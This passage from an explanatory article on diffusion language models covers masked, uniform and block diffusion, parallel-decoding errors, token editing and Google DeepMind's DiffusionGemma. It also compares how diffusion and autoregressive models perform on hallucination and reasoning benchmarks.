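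Practice at predicting A still leaves something to explain. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches a masked model to fill a gap to the left of B, whereas a reversed question puts the gap to the right. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how learning can carry over from one position to the other. In a simplified one-layer diffusion model, the support that a visible B gives to A as the missing token is

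support = α × Y

Here Y is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α is how strongly the gap attends to B. Position affects α but not Y. Suppose training raises Y from 0 to 4. If α is 0.5 when the gap is on the left and 0.3 when it is on the right, the support for A rises to 2 in the trained order and to 1.2 in the reverse order, which the model never saw in training.

Jeon and colleagues proved that training strengthens Y and that, under certain statistical assumptions, the attention scores in the two orders tend to rise and fall together. They found signs of the same mechanism in LLaDA and Dream, although real networks have many layers and may not satisfy those assumptions.

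A model can answer questions about a fact in both directions without having a single record of it. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart in both kinds of model. A simple classifier also had trouble telling such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. The models seem to have stored each direction separately instead of learning the general rule that one direction implies the other.

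### Probable and improbable answers

Next-token training also teaches a model which texts are common, and this can interfere with tasks that have one correct answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that language models were more accurate when the correct output was probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter, such as decoding a simple cipher.

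For example, suppose the evidence from a coded message favours the correct but unusual sentence over a familiar one by 10 to 1. If the familiar sentence is 100 times as common in the training text, a model that combines the two will prefer the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. Favouring common sentences helps when the input is ambiguous, since the common reading is then usually correct. A follow-up study of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, found that training a model to reason weakened the effect but did not remove it.

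But rarity can't explain every failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed on star graphs even after training on many examples of exactly the same kind. Sensitivity to probability doesn't depend on left-to-right order, either. A diffusion model also learns which texts are common, so it should have a similar preference for familiar answers unless some other part of its training counteracts it.

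## How does a diffusion language model write text?

Trainin and colleagues trained diffusion models on star graphs. The models were nearly perfect when they filled one or two nodes per step, but much worse when they filled eight. In general, diffusion language models are faster but less accurate when they choose more tokens per step, because they don't check that the tokens chosen together fit with each other.

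### Masked diffusion

The simplest and most common design is masked diffusion, in which a model learns to restore hidden words. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used it to train LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a text and draw a number t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask symbol with probability t.
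3. Have the network predict all the hidden tokens at once, using the visible text on both sides.
4. Adjust the network so that the true tokens become more probable.

The quantity that training minimises is

L = −E[(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | xₜ)]

Here xₜ is the partly masked text and xᵢ is the true token at position i. The sum covers only the masked positions, and E is the average over texts, values of t and choices of masked tokens.

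Suppose t is 1/3 and the model is given "The ___ of Australia is ___". If it assigns "capital" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" a probability of 0.8, the natural logarithms add up to −0.916, and the loss is 3 × 0.916, or 2.75. The factor 1/t compensates for the number of masked tokens, so that a lightly masked text counts as much as a heavily masked one.

BERT learned from a similar exercise, but with a fixed share of hidden tokens. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains that training with varying shares lets a model generate text. A model that writes from scratch has to handle every stage between a blank text and a nearly finished one.

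To generate text, the model starts with every position masked. At each step, it predicts all the masked tokens, and the decoder keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. The table shows how the model might answer a question about Australia's capital if the decoder keeps two words per step.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ |
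| After step 1 | The | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ | Canberra |
| After step 2 | The | capital | ___ | ___ | is | Canberra |
| After step 3 | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Canberra |

In step 1, the model guesses all six words, but the decoder keeps only two. In step 2, the model can use "Canberra" to help predict the words before it, which a left-to-right model could not do. The diffusion model also finishes in three passes through the network instead of six.

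In theory, the decoder should choose at random which guesses to keep, but Nie and colleagues got good results by keeping the ones with the highest probability. They call hiding the other guesses "remasking", although the decoder never hides a token it kept in an earlier step.

The user also has to set the number of positions in advance. If the answer is shorter, LLaDA fills the remaining positions with end-of-text tokens, which the program then removes.

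### Words that do not fit together

Suppose the correct answer is "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. The first word is then equally likely to be "New" or "Los", and the second is equally likely to be "York" or "Angeles". If the decoder draws both words in the same step, it draws them independently, so it writes "New Angeles" a quarter of the time and "Los York" another quarter, making half its answers wrong. If it instead fills in "New" first and runs the model again, "York" becomes certain.

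Better training would not prevent this error, because the model's probabilities for each word are already exact. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes this point in general, and *ParallelBench* (2025) gives a lower limit on the error, which holds even for an optimally designed model. This error is separate from the minimum error that Kalai and colleagues derived, because a model that has learned both city names perfectly can still write "Los York".

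The amount of information lost by filling k positions together is

C = H(Y₁) + … + H(Yₖ) − H(Y₁, …, Yₖ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Y₁ to Yₖ are the tokens. Each word in the example has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the pair, because there are only two valid answers. The loss is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

Now suppose the valid answers are "red car", "red bus", "blue car" and "blue bus", all equally likely. Each word still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the pair has 2, so C is zero and the decoder can safely fill both words at once. The probabilities at each position look the same as in the city example, so a decoder that reads only those probabilities can't distinguish the two cases, as *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* (2026) points out.

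It can, however, limit the damage. A group of words is at least as uncertain as its most uncertain word. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (2026) uses this to show that C can't exceed the sum of the separate entropies minus the largest one. C is therefore small when all but one of the chosen tokens are almost certain.

Taking more steps also helps. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves that, for a model with perfect predictions, an upper limit on the total error is inversely proportional to the number of steps. Generating one token per step eliminates this error, but the model then needs as many steps as a left-to-right model.

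### Fluent text and correct text

The number of steps a model needs depends on how text quality is measured. Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, studied masked diffusion using two measures. One was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text token by token and is a rough guide to fluency. The other was the share of sequences that contain any error.

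For languages in which each token depends only on a few tokens before it, they proved that the number of steps needed for near-optimal perplexity does not grow with the length of the text. But they also constructed a language with 16 symbols in which more than half the generated sequences contain an error if the number of steps is only a certain fixed fraction of the length. Generating fully correct sequences in that language therefore takes about twice as many steps when the text is twice as long, as it does with an autoregressive model.

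Both results can hold at once. Suppose a decoder fills in words in pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not fitting together. The average quality of the words hardly suffers, however long the text is. But the chance that a text of 1,000 pairs contains no mismatch is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 5,000 pairs it is below 1%. This is the same exponential decay as in LeCun's formula, but here it is caused by writing words in parallel.

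Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on artificial languages with sequences of up to 512 tokens. The diffusion models needed only about 64 steps to match the perplexity of autoregressive models. But they still produced some faulty sequences after 2,048 steps, whereas the autoregressive models produced none.

One diffusion model needed 32 steps to write 1,024 tokens of ordinary English about as fluently as GPT-2 Medium, an autoregressive model of similar size. It was only 2.28 times as fast because each of its steps takes more computation. Another diffusion model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems dropped sharply when it used fewer steps than its answer had tokens.

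The proofs concern simple artificial languages and plain masked models, which can't correct a mismatch later. They show that diffusion can't always be both fast and exact, but not how often ordinary writing requires a separate step for each token.

### Changing a token after filling it

If the decoder in the earlier table had put "Sydney" in the last position at step 1, a plain masked model would never change it. In training, every visible token is correct and the loss covers only hidden positions, so the model isn't trained to replace a wrong word. The decoder also has no operation for replacing one, so LeCun's complaint about ordinary decoders applies here too.

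Exposure bias therefore also remains. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers it particularly severe in diffusion models, because filling positions in parallel introduces more errors. The paper reports that after a mistake, these models become less confident and fill fewer positions per step.

Remasking in the strict sense hides some tokens that the decoder has already kept, so the model can predict them again when more of the text is visible. In the example, the decoder could hide "Sydney" at step 3, and the model might then predict "Canberra".

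Kuleshov and colleagues measured the effect of remasking with MAUVE, an automatic score for similarity to human text. A plain masked model scored 0.04. With remasking, the score was 0.40 after 1,024 steps and 0.66 after 4,096, compared with 0.76 for an autoregressive model. This improvement takes many extra steps, so it loses much of the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

Token editing replaces a wrong token directly, without masking it first. LLaDA2.1, a later member of the LLaDA family, applies two rules at every step:

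- Fill a masked position if the most probable token there has a probability above a first threshold.
- Replace a filled token if a different token is now the most probable and its probability is above a second threshold.

If the second threshold were 0.9, for example, the model would replace "Sydney" with "Canberra" once it gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.95. To prepare the model for this, Bie and colleagues trained it to restore both masked tokens and tokens they had replaced at random.

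Because LLaDA2.1 can edit tokens it has already written, it can fill positions at lower confidence. Its "speedy mode" uses a low first threshold, so the model fills many positions early and corrects errors later by editing. Its "quality mode" uses a higher threshold. The 100-billion-parameter version wrote 5.93 tokens per pass in speedy mode and 3.64 in quality mode, but its average benchmark score was about one point lower in speedy mode.

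Like Diab's autoregressive editing models, LLaDA2.1 may miss wrong but plausible words such as "Sydney". Bie and colleagues say that very low thresholds can still cause "stuttering", such as repeated phrases, and that speedy mode sometimes performs poorly in general conversation.

### Random tokens instead of masks

Another way to make every token replaceable is to change how training corrupts the text that the model learns to restore. Uniform diffusion replaces tokens with others drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra" might become "The violin of Australia is seven". To generate text, the model starts from random tokens and gradually turns them into text.

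A mask marks a position the model has to fill in. When random tokens replace the original ones instead, the model has to predict which tokens are wrong as well as what should replace them. But because any token could be wrong, the model learns to re-predict all of them, so it can still change a token it chose several steps earlier.

According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models usually train faster and predict text better. Uniform models are better at correcting errors, so they can write in fewer steps.

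Continuous diffusion adds a different kind of noise. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds small random changes to these numbers, much as an image diffusion model does to pixels. The model learns to remove this noise. When it writes, it adjusts all the embeddings a little at each step, and the system converts them back into tokens.

Converting embeddings back to tokens can introduce errors, because most lists of numbers do not correspond to any token. When an embedding falls between tokens, rounding it to the nearest one may produce an unrelated word. Some designs avoid rounding by having the network predict a probability for each token instead.

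### Writing in blocks

A canvas of fixed length is awkward for a chatbot, which may need to write ten words or ten pages. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, combined diffusion with left-to-right writing to solve this. The model refines one block of tokens by diffusion, adds the finished block to the text, and then starts the next. In symbols,

p(x) = Πᵦ p(block b | all earlier blocks)

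This is the chain rule again, with blocks in place of tokens. The model is autoregressive if each block contains one token, and a pure diffusion model if one block covers the whole text. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 16 tokens for Nemotron's diffusion models, 32 for LLaDA and 256 for DiffusionGemma.

Block diffusion is also faster, because the system can store its calculations for finished blocks instead of repeating them at every step. However, the model can usually revise only the current block. In an answer of 2,000 tokens written in blocks of 256, a false date in the first block normally can't be changed once the model starts the second, and the seven remaining blocks may build on it. Errors can therefore still snowball from one block to the next.

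LLaDA2.1 can optionally reopen earlier blocks after writing later ones. On ten benchmarks, this raised the larger model's average score by about two points but reduced its output from 5.82 to 5.14 tokens per pass.

### DiffusionGemma

Google's DiffusionGemma combines several of these ideas. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, announced it on 10 June 2026 as an open model that generates text up to four times faster. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a uniform diffusion model that writes in canvases of 256 tokens:

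1. The model reads the prompt from left to right and stores the results.
2. The system fills a canvas with 256 random tokens.
3. The model predicts probabilities for every position, using the prompt and the whole canvas.
4. The sampler draws a token for each position and accepts those where the model is most certain. It puts new random tokens in all other positions.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to 48 times. They stop early if the model is almost certain about the whole canvas and its best guesses have stayed the same for two steps in a row.
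6. The system adds the finished canvas to the text, freezes it and starts another.

On average, a canvas takes about 12 denoising steps. Code usually takes fewer than ordinary language, and harder problems take more than easy ones.

The rule in step 4 guards against mismatched words. The sampler ranks positions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts as many as it can while the entropies of all but the last add up to no more than 0.1. That sum is the upper limit on C described earlier, so the possible loss at each step is small if the model's probabilities are accurate. In the city example, each word has an entropy of 0.69 on the scale the sampler uses, so the sampler would accept only one of the two words and leave the other for the next step.

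The sampler selects again at every step, so it can also drop a token that it accepted earlier. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, counted 4,524 such reversals in 600 generated answers, an average of 7.5 per answer, though 220 of the answers had none. They call DiffusionGemma a masked model, but its developers report that it uses random tokens rather than masks.

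DiffusionGemma also uses self-conditioning, which feeds the predictions from one step into the next. Without it, the model would lose most of the information in its predictions for a position whenever the sampler put a random token there. Suppose the model gives "York" a probability of 0.6 and "Angeles" 0.4. The system averages the embeddings of the two words with these weights, passes the result through a small network and gives it to the model at the next step. The model can then use both predictions, even if the canvas has a random token such as "pineapple" in that position.

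In one example, Google DeepMind asked DiffusionGemma and the autoregressive model it is based on, Gemma 4, for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. Both models had their separate reasoning mode switched off. Gemma 4 began with −1, worked out that the answer was −25, and then had to correct itself. DiffusionGemma also guessed −1 first, but changed it to −15 and then to −25 while filling in the reasoning, so its finished text contained only the correct answer. A single example chosen by the developers can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a diffusion model can use later text on a canvas to correct earlier text.

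#### From Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind converted an existing model instead of training a new one. It started with a version of Gemma 4 that has 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of which are active for any one token. The conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as training the original model did.

In the first stage, the model learned to restore canvases of text in which random tokens had replaced some of the true ones. After this stage, it wrote well when it could take many steps, but when limited to 48 steps it often produced repetition loops. Loops are very predictable, so the model's predictions became almost certain and the early-stopping rule ended generation.

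The second stage combined reinforcement learning with training the model to reach its own best results in fewer steps. This raised the output from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20 and removed most of the loops. In rare cases, the finished model still repeats a word endlessly, as in "the the the". Google DeepMind attributes this to the small number of steps. Repetition loops can therefore also occur without left-to-right generation.

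DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right. It scores lower than Gemma 4 on benchmarks, and its developers attribute the gap partly to the short conversion and the emphasis on speed.

#### Speed

On one Nvidia H100 chip serving a single user, a denoising step takes 13.56 milliseconds and yields 19.74 tokens on average, which works out to 1,456 tokens per second. Gemma 4 produces 204 tokens per second on the same chip, or 303 with a technique that drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them.

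DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions at each step, yet a step takes only 3.2 times as long as Gemma 4 needs for one token. With a single user, an autoregressive model spends much of its time moving its parameters from memory, and the chip's calculating units are often idle. Diffusion uses this idle capacity to process many positions at once, but an autoregressive system can also use it by serving many users together. At about 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 began to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma, although Google DeepMind had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for serving many users.

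### From 2021 to 2026

Diffusion became a leading method for generating images around 2020, and researchers soon adapted it to text. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, dates the first attempts to 2021, when three methods (multinomial diffusion, D3PM and SUNDAE) replaced the gradual noise used for images with changes to whole tokens. Diffusion appealed to researchers partly because it seemed to avoid exposure bias and make it easier to fill gaps in a text.

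In 2022, Diffusion-LM introduced continuous diffusion on embeddings, and many similar models followed. Almost all new work after 2023 returned to discrete tokens. Dieleman speculates that ChatGPT's success made researchers care more about matching autoregressive models' performance. Continuous diffusion looked unpromising by that standard, because a 2023 study had found one such model 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one.

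Discrete models caught up in 2024, at least at small sizes. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo et al., 2024) showed that masked diffusion worked better than people had thought when it had a simpler objective and a good training recipe. LLaDA and Inception's Mercury, the first commercial diffusion language model, followed in 2025. By the end of that year, the LLaDA family had reached 100 billion parameters.

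LLaDA2.1, Mercury 2, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion and DiffusionGemma appeared in the first half of 2026. Researchers also began returning to continuous diffusion, though it is still unclear how well it works at larger sizes.

People were first drawn to diffusion mainly as a way to correct the flaws of left-to-right writing. The main attraction is now speed, which Google DeepMind presents as diffusion's main advantage. As of October 2026, nobody had trained a diffusion language model at the scale of the leading autoregressive ones. Kuleshov and colleagues still consider it an open question whether diffusion can make models more capable, not just faster.

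## Do diffusion language models hallucinate less?

Little evidence so far suggests that diffusion makes language models more truthful. In the most direct comparison, two diffusion models gave false answers more often than similar autoregressive models. Some newer diffusion models do about as well as related autoregressive models, but it is often unclear whether diffusion affected their results.

### Two matched pairs

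*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compares two pairs of base models. LLaDA-8B and LLaMA-3-8B have similar networks and are about the same size, but they learned from different text. Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are a better match, because Dream started from Qwen's weights and so began with everything Qwen had learned.

They adapted three tests from HalluLens, a benchmark for hallucination:

- 5,000 short questions about facts in Wikipedia.
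- 250 requests for answers of up to 1,024 tokens on Wikipedia topics. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into single claims and checked them against the article.
- Questions about 2,000 invented names of living things and medicines. The right response is to say that no such thing exists.

Gemini also judged the other two tests. On a sample of its judgments, it agreed with human raters 87.8% of the time.

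| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions declined | 28.72% | 21.40% | 18.12% | 26.96% |
| False answers, as a share of answers given | 85.94% | 95.13% | 89.06% | 92.54% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 10.30% | 3.92% | 9.06% | 6.04% |
| Long answers: precision | 0.408 | 0.271 | 0.376 | 0.345 |
| Long answers: recall | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.441 | 0.400 |
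| Long answers: combined score | 0.306 | 0.272 | 0.387 | 0.340 |
| Invented names treated as real | 73.35% | 87.10% | 94.05% | 98.50% |

Precision is the share of claims that the article supports. Recall rises with the number of supported claims, up to 32 per answer. LLaDA had slightly better recall than LLaMA but made many more unsupported claims. On everything else except refusals, both diffusion models did worse than the models they were paired with.

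The gap on short questions was 9 percentage points for LLaDA and 3.5 for Dream. Each model gave thousands of answers, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. LLaDA's gap may be larger partly because of its training data, which its comparison doesn't control for.

### Broken answers

Guo and Tan also had people label 200 faulty answers from the two diffusion models, and describe three recurring problems.

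In premature termination, the answer stops abruptly. When asked about an invented medicine, one model wrote only "Sure, I can help you with that". Guo and Tan think this happens when a model has filled two stretches of text separately and can't join them.

In incomplete denoising, fragments or empty symbols appear where the content should be. One answer included the words "had a crew of" about a class of boats, with no number after them. Another consisted of the letters "ers" over and over. The suggested cause is that the model places nonsense tokens late in the canvas and then fits the rest of the text around them.

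In context intrusion, the answer switches to an unrelated subject. One answer named a mushroom, then explained how to find the area of a triangle. Guo and Tan suggest that the model first filled a later position with a common token, such as a number or a programming keyword, and then wrote text leading up to it.

| Problem | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | 18% | 13% |
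| Incomplete denoising | 60% | 44% |
| Context intrusion | 38% | 58% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers had several problems. Guo and Tan call these problems unique to diffusion, but they labelled no answers from LLaMA or Qwen. Autoregressive base models can also ramble after answering a question, since nobody has trained them to stop. Guo and Tan based their proposed causes on reading the outputs, and these causes remain untested.

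A hallucination is usually a plausible false statement, and a missing crew number isn't one. But Gemini had to label every short answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, so it may have counted some broken answers as incorrect. The diffusion models may therefore have scored worse partly because they failed to write readable text. Guo and Tan do not report the rates without broken answers.

### Extra denoising steps

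In the main tests, the diffusion models had one denoising step per token, so mismatches between words chosen at the same time should explain little of the gap. Guo and Tan also repeated the long-answer test with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 steps. LLaDA's combined score stayed at about 0.27. Dream's rose with every increase but reached only 0.340 with 1,024 steps, compared with 0.387 for Qwen.

Guo and Tan attribute the difference to the order in which the models write. LLaDA must fill a fixed number of positions per step and picks those where it is most confident. These usually come right after the text it has already written, so it writes almost from left to right, and extra steps only make each addition smaller. Dream picks the positions with the lowest entropy and has no fixed quota. In an answer about the Teton Range, it had placed "Park" by step 16 but had not yet filled a gap before it.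 Smaller steps therefore give Dream more chances to use later words when filling earlier positions.

This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in their training. A better test would run the same model under each rule for choosing positions.

### Limits that could reverse the result

Counting refusals reverses the comparison between Dream and Qwen. Dream's rate of 92.54% and Qwen's of 89.06% cover only the questions each model answered, and Dream declined more often. Out of all the questions, Dream answered about 67% falsely and Qwen about 73%. If a correct answer earned one point and a false answer lost one, Dream would score −61 per 100 questions and Qwen −64, while a model that never answered would score 0. Dream's refusals are not good evidence of caution, however, since it treated almost every invented name as real. In the other pair, LLaDA still had the higher rate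 out of all the questions, with about 75% answered falsely compared with about 61% for LLaMA.

The length of the canvas could matter too. Guo and Tan acknowledge that the diffusion models were not trained to refine 1,024 positions at once, and that the models' error rates may differ in real use. If the long canvas caused many of the broken answers, having the models write in shorter blocks might close a gap as small as Dream's.

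All four base models were wrong on more than 85% of the questions they answered. These error rates don't favour either method, but we can infer little from them about how often a finished chatbot makes things up. The models also couldn't edit tokens they had already chosen, though allowing edits would change the result only if editing corrects facts.

Even the Dream comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generation method, because the training that turned Qwen into Dream may have erased some of Qwen's knowledge. Results for DiffusionGemma suggest that such losses can be substantial. Google DeepMind tested the model with the same weights in two ways, generating text by diffusion and from left to right. On MMMLU, a multilingual exam in many subjects, it scored 81.5% with diffusion and 82.2% from left to right, while the original Gemma 4 scored 86.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, the scores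 were 77.6%, 78.8% and 82.6%. Most of the drop from Gemma 4's scores therefore came from the conversion.

With reasoning switched off, generating from left to right recovered all the points lost on MMMLU, but still only about a quarter of those lost on MMLU-Pro. Both are multiple-choice exams, so they measure knowledge rather than how often a model invents an answer.

### Models after post-training

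Guo and Tan ran the same tests on models trained to follow instructions. They added Fast-dLLM v2, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and generates text in blocks, and LLaDA2.0-mini, which started from the autoregressive Ling-mini-2.0.

| Model | False answers, as a share of answers given | Long answers: combined score | Invented names treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 81.15% | 0.430 | 96.30% |
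| LLaDA-8B-Instruct (diffusion) | 94.80% | 0.218 | 87.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.92% | 0.469 | 79.55% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct (diffusion) | 93.06% | 0.122 | 47.95% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 (diffusion) | 91.19% | 0.408 | 78.60% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 90.58% | 0.429 | 80.20% |
| LLaDA2.0-mini (diffusion) | 89.89% | 0.369 | 39.25% |

On short questions, LLaDA2.0-mini roughly matched its autoregressive partner, and the other three diffusion models did worse. Fast-dLLM v2 was built to write in blocks, yet it still had a higher rate of false answers than Qwen. It also declined far fewer questions (2.30%, compared with Qwen's 18.80%), which probably explains some of the difference.

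The diffusion models look much better on invented names, but this seems to come largely from their post-training. Dream often replied that it could not give information about medicines, which counts as a success when the medicine doesn't exist. LLaDA2.0-mini refused in stock phrases, and 564 of its 1,215 refusals began with the same one. Guo and Tan can't tell whether it recognised gaps in its knowledge or had just learned to refuse more readily.

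Precision alone can be misleading. When asked for long answers, Dream had a precision of 0.950, more than twice Qwen's, because it wrote almost nothing. All its answers together contained 23 claims, while Qwen's contained 13,281.

Neither method has a consistent advantage in larger models. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Bie and colleagues report 72.93% accuracy for the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 and 69.76% for Ling-flash-2.0, an autoregressive model from the same company. Among the smaller versions, Ling scored higher, with 55.63% to LLaDA2.1's 54.24%. These scores do not distinguish wrong answers from refusals.

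### Invented objects in pictures

A model can describe a photograph without recalling rare facts, because the information is in the image. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) had six diffusion models and four autoregressive ones describe 500 photographs, then counted how many objects in each description were not in the picture.

| Model | Invented objects, as a share of objects mentioned | Average length in words |
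|---|---|---|
| Dream-VL (diffusion) | 11.69% | 76.4 |
| InternVL2.5 | 12.63% | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.99% | 97.9 |
| LLaVA-Next | 14.50% | 98.8 |
| LaViDa-Dream (diffusion) | 15.13% | 92.8 |
| LLaDA-V (diffusion) | 15.57% | 108.2 |
| LaViDa-LLaDA (diffusion) | 18.43% | 109.1 |
| Dimple (diffusion) | 19.59% | 99.2 |
| MMaDA (diffusion) | 19.75% | 63.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.62% | 87.3 |

Dream-VL had the lowest rate, so a diffusion model can be among the most accurate at this task. Its descriptions were shorter than those of the best autoregressive models, which may have helped, since a brief description can include only the obvious objects. Halving its denoising steps shortened its descriptions to 55.5 words and lowered its rate to 10.06%. But MMaDA's results show that short descriptions aren't always accurate.

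Dimple allows a closer comparison because it was trained on the same data as LLaVA-Next, an autoregressive model. The two were equally accurate on one set of yes/no questions about whether an object was in an image, but Dimple described more objects that weren't there when it generated free-form text. The models may still differ in other ways, such as the part of the network that processes the image.

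To test the effect of the generation method, Atabuzzaman and Thomas made two of the diffusion models write from left to right, one token per step, with the same weights. Dimple's rate of invented objects fell from 19.59% to 16.23%, and LaViDa-LLaDA's fell from 18.43% to 17.50%. The researchers conclude that the order of writing mostly affects fluency, since the share of Dimple's descriptions with language errors fell from 13.8% to 2.0%. That seems to understate the effect on Dimple's hallucinations, because the change removed about two thirds of the gap between its rate of invented objects and LLaVA-Next's.

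Filling more positions at once, by contrast, produced many mismatched words but few additional invented objects. When LaViDa-LLaDA used half as many steps, the share of its descriptions with language errors rose from 3.0% to 87.6%, while its rate of invented objects rose only from 18.43% to 18.87%.

The two LaViDa models also filled in the words for invented objects later in denoising than the words for real ones, by 22 to 26 steps out of 128. If we picked one invented and one real object at random, the word for the invented one would appear later about two times in three. This delay is too weak a signal to filter out errors reliably, but it could help decide which words to check.

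Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking in Spikes*, looked instead for steps at which a model's average uncertainty suddenly rises. In LLaDA-V and Dream-VL, about 80% of hallucinated tokens appeared at such steps, and most of these steps came in the first half of generation. This is hard to reconcile with the late appearance of invented objects in the LaViDa models. But the two studies used different models and signals, and a word can appear later than others without appearing near the end.

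Xu and colleagues used the jumps to decide when a model should delay choosing tokens. At these steps, their method feeds a blend of the likely tokens back into the model several times before choosing any, much like self-conditioning in DiffusionGemma. The method doesn't increase the total number of passes through the network. LLaDA-V's accuracy on yes/no questions about objects rose from 89.6% to 91.5%, and Dream-VL's rose from 82.6% to 85.7%.

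### Does editing remove false statements?

A model that can revise its tokens might correct falsehoods that a plain masked model has to keep. In one test of this, Xu and colleagues also ran LLaDA-V with WINO, a decoder that remasks unreliable tokens. Accuracy on the yes/no questions rose only from 89.6% to 89.8%. Scores on two broader hallucination benchmarks rose from 3.35 to 3.43 out of 6 and from 2.71 to 2.96 out of 5. Remasking seems to help a little when the model can check its words against a picture.

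For facts stored in the model's weights, the evidence is weaker. LLaDA2.1 scored higher on TriviaQA than LLaDA2.0, which had no token editing, but the newer model had also gone through reinforcement learning. Bie and colleagues ran a cleaner test by letting LLaDA2.1 reopen earlier blocks as well as edit the current one. Accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed, going from 72.55% to 72.45% for the larger model and from 53.33% to 53.41% for the smaller one. The same change raised the larger model's score on a set of logic puzzles from 84.20% to 88.20%.

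This difference makes sense because a later line of a puzzle can reveal a contradiction in an earlier one, but the rest of a biography won't usually supply a birthday the model doesn't know.

LLaDA2.1 may also miss errors because it was trained to correct random wrong words, whereas its own mistakes are usually plausible. In *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, Yao (2026) retrained the smaller LLaDA2.1 to correct errors from its own drafts. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose only from 43.71% to 44.59%, while edits per answer fell by about half. Yao's scoring seems to have been stricter than that of Bie and colleagues. Some of the gain may come from the additional training, since Yao did not train a second model on the same text with random errors for comparison.

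Editing can even prevent the model from answering. When asked which dog breed, besides the Newfoundland, shares its name with an area on Canada's east coast, the original model wrote 7,819 tokens, including text about ice hockey teams, and made 59 edits, but gave no usable answer. The retrained model wrote "labrador" and made no edits.

The retraining helped much more on Chinese school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 82.33% to 87.80%. In one problem, the original model correctly worked out a distance of 1,440 km and then gave 4,440 km as its final answer. Most of the improvement came from fixing slips like this one, where the correct number was already in the text.

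## How well do diffusion language models reason?

Diffusion language models can solve hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. DiffusionGemma, the model with the most informative test results, reasons worse than the autoregressive model it came from, especially on some of the hardest problems. Other diffusion models roughly match autoregressive models of similar size, so diffusion models do not necessarily reason worse.

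### One set of weights, two ways of writing

Google DeepMind tested DiffusionGemma when it generated text by diffusion and when it generated text from left to right, and compared both with the original Gemma 4. In the results below, the models reasoned before answering in all three cases.

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
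| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 73.2% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| BigBench EH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 47.6% | 59.1% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.7% |

The first two columns differ only in how the model writes, and the last two show the effect of the conversion. On AIME, writing by diffusion lowered the score by 15.1 points, or four to five of the 30 problems, and the conversion lowered it by 4.1. On GPQA Diamond, diffusion lowered the score by 6.6 points and the conversion by 2.5. On LiveCodeBench, the conversion lowered the score more, by 5.7 points compared with 2.3 for diffusion. GSM8K is too easy to show clear differences among the three columns.

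With reasoning switched off, most of the drop in AIME scores came from the conversion. Gemma 4 scored 80.0%, while the converted model scored 57.5% when generating left to right and 50.8% by diffusion. On LiveCodeBench, diffusion scored slightly higher than left-to-right generation, at 60.6% against 58.3%. Diffusion therefore seems to be a handicap mainly when the model reasons at length. Google DeepMind also found during the conversion that the model soon learned to give short answers, but its longer reasoning often collapsed into stuttering or loops, which took much more training to fix.

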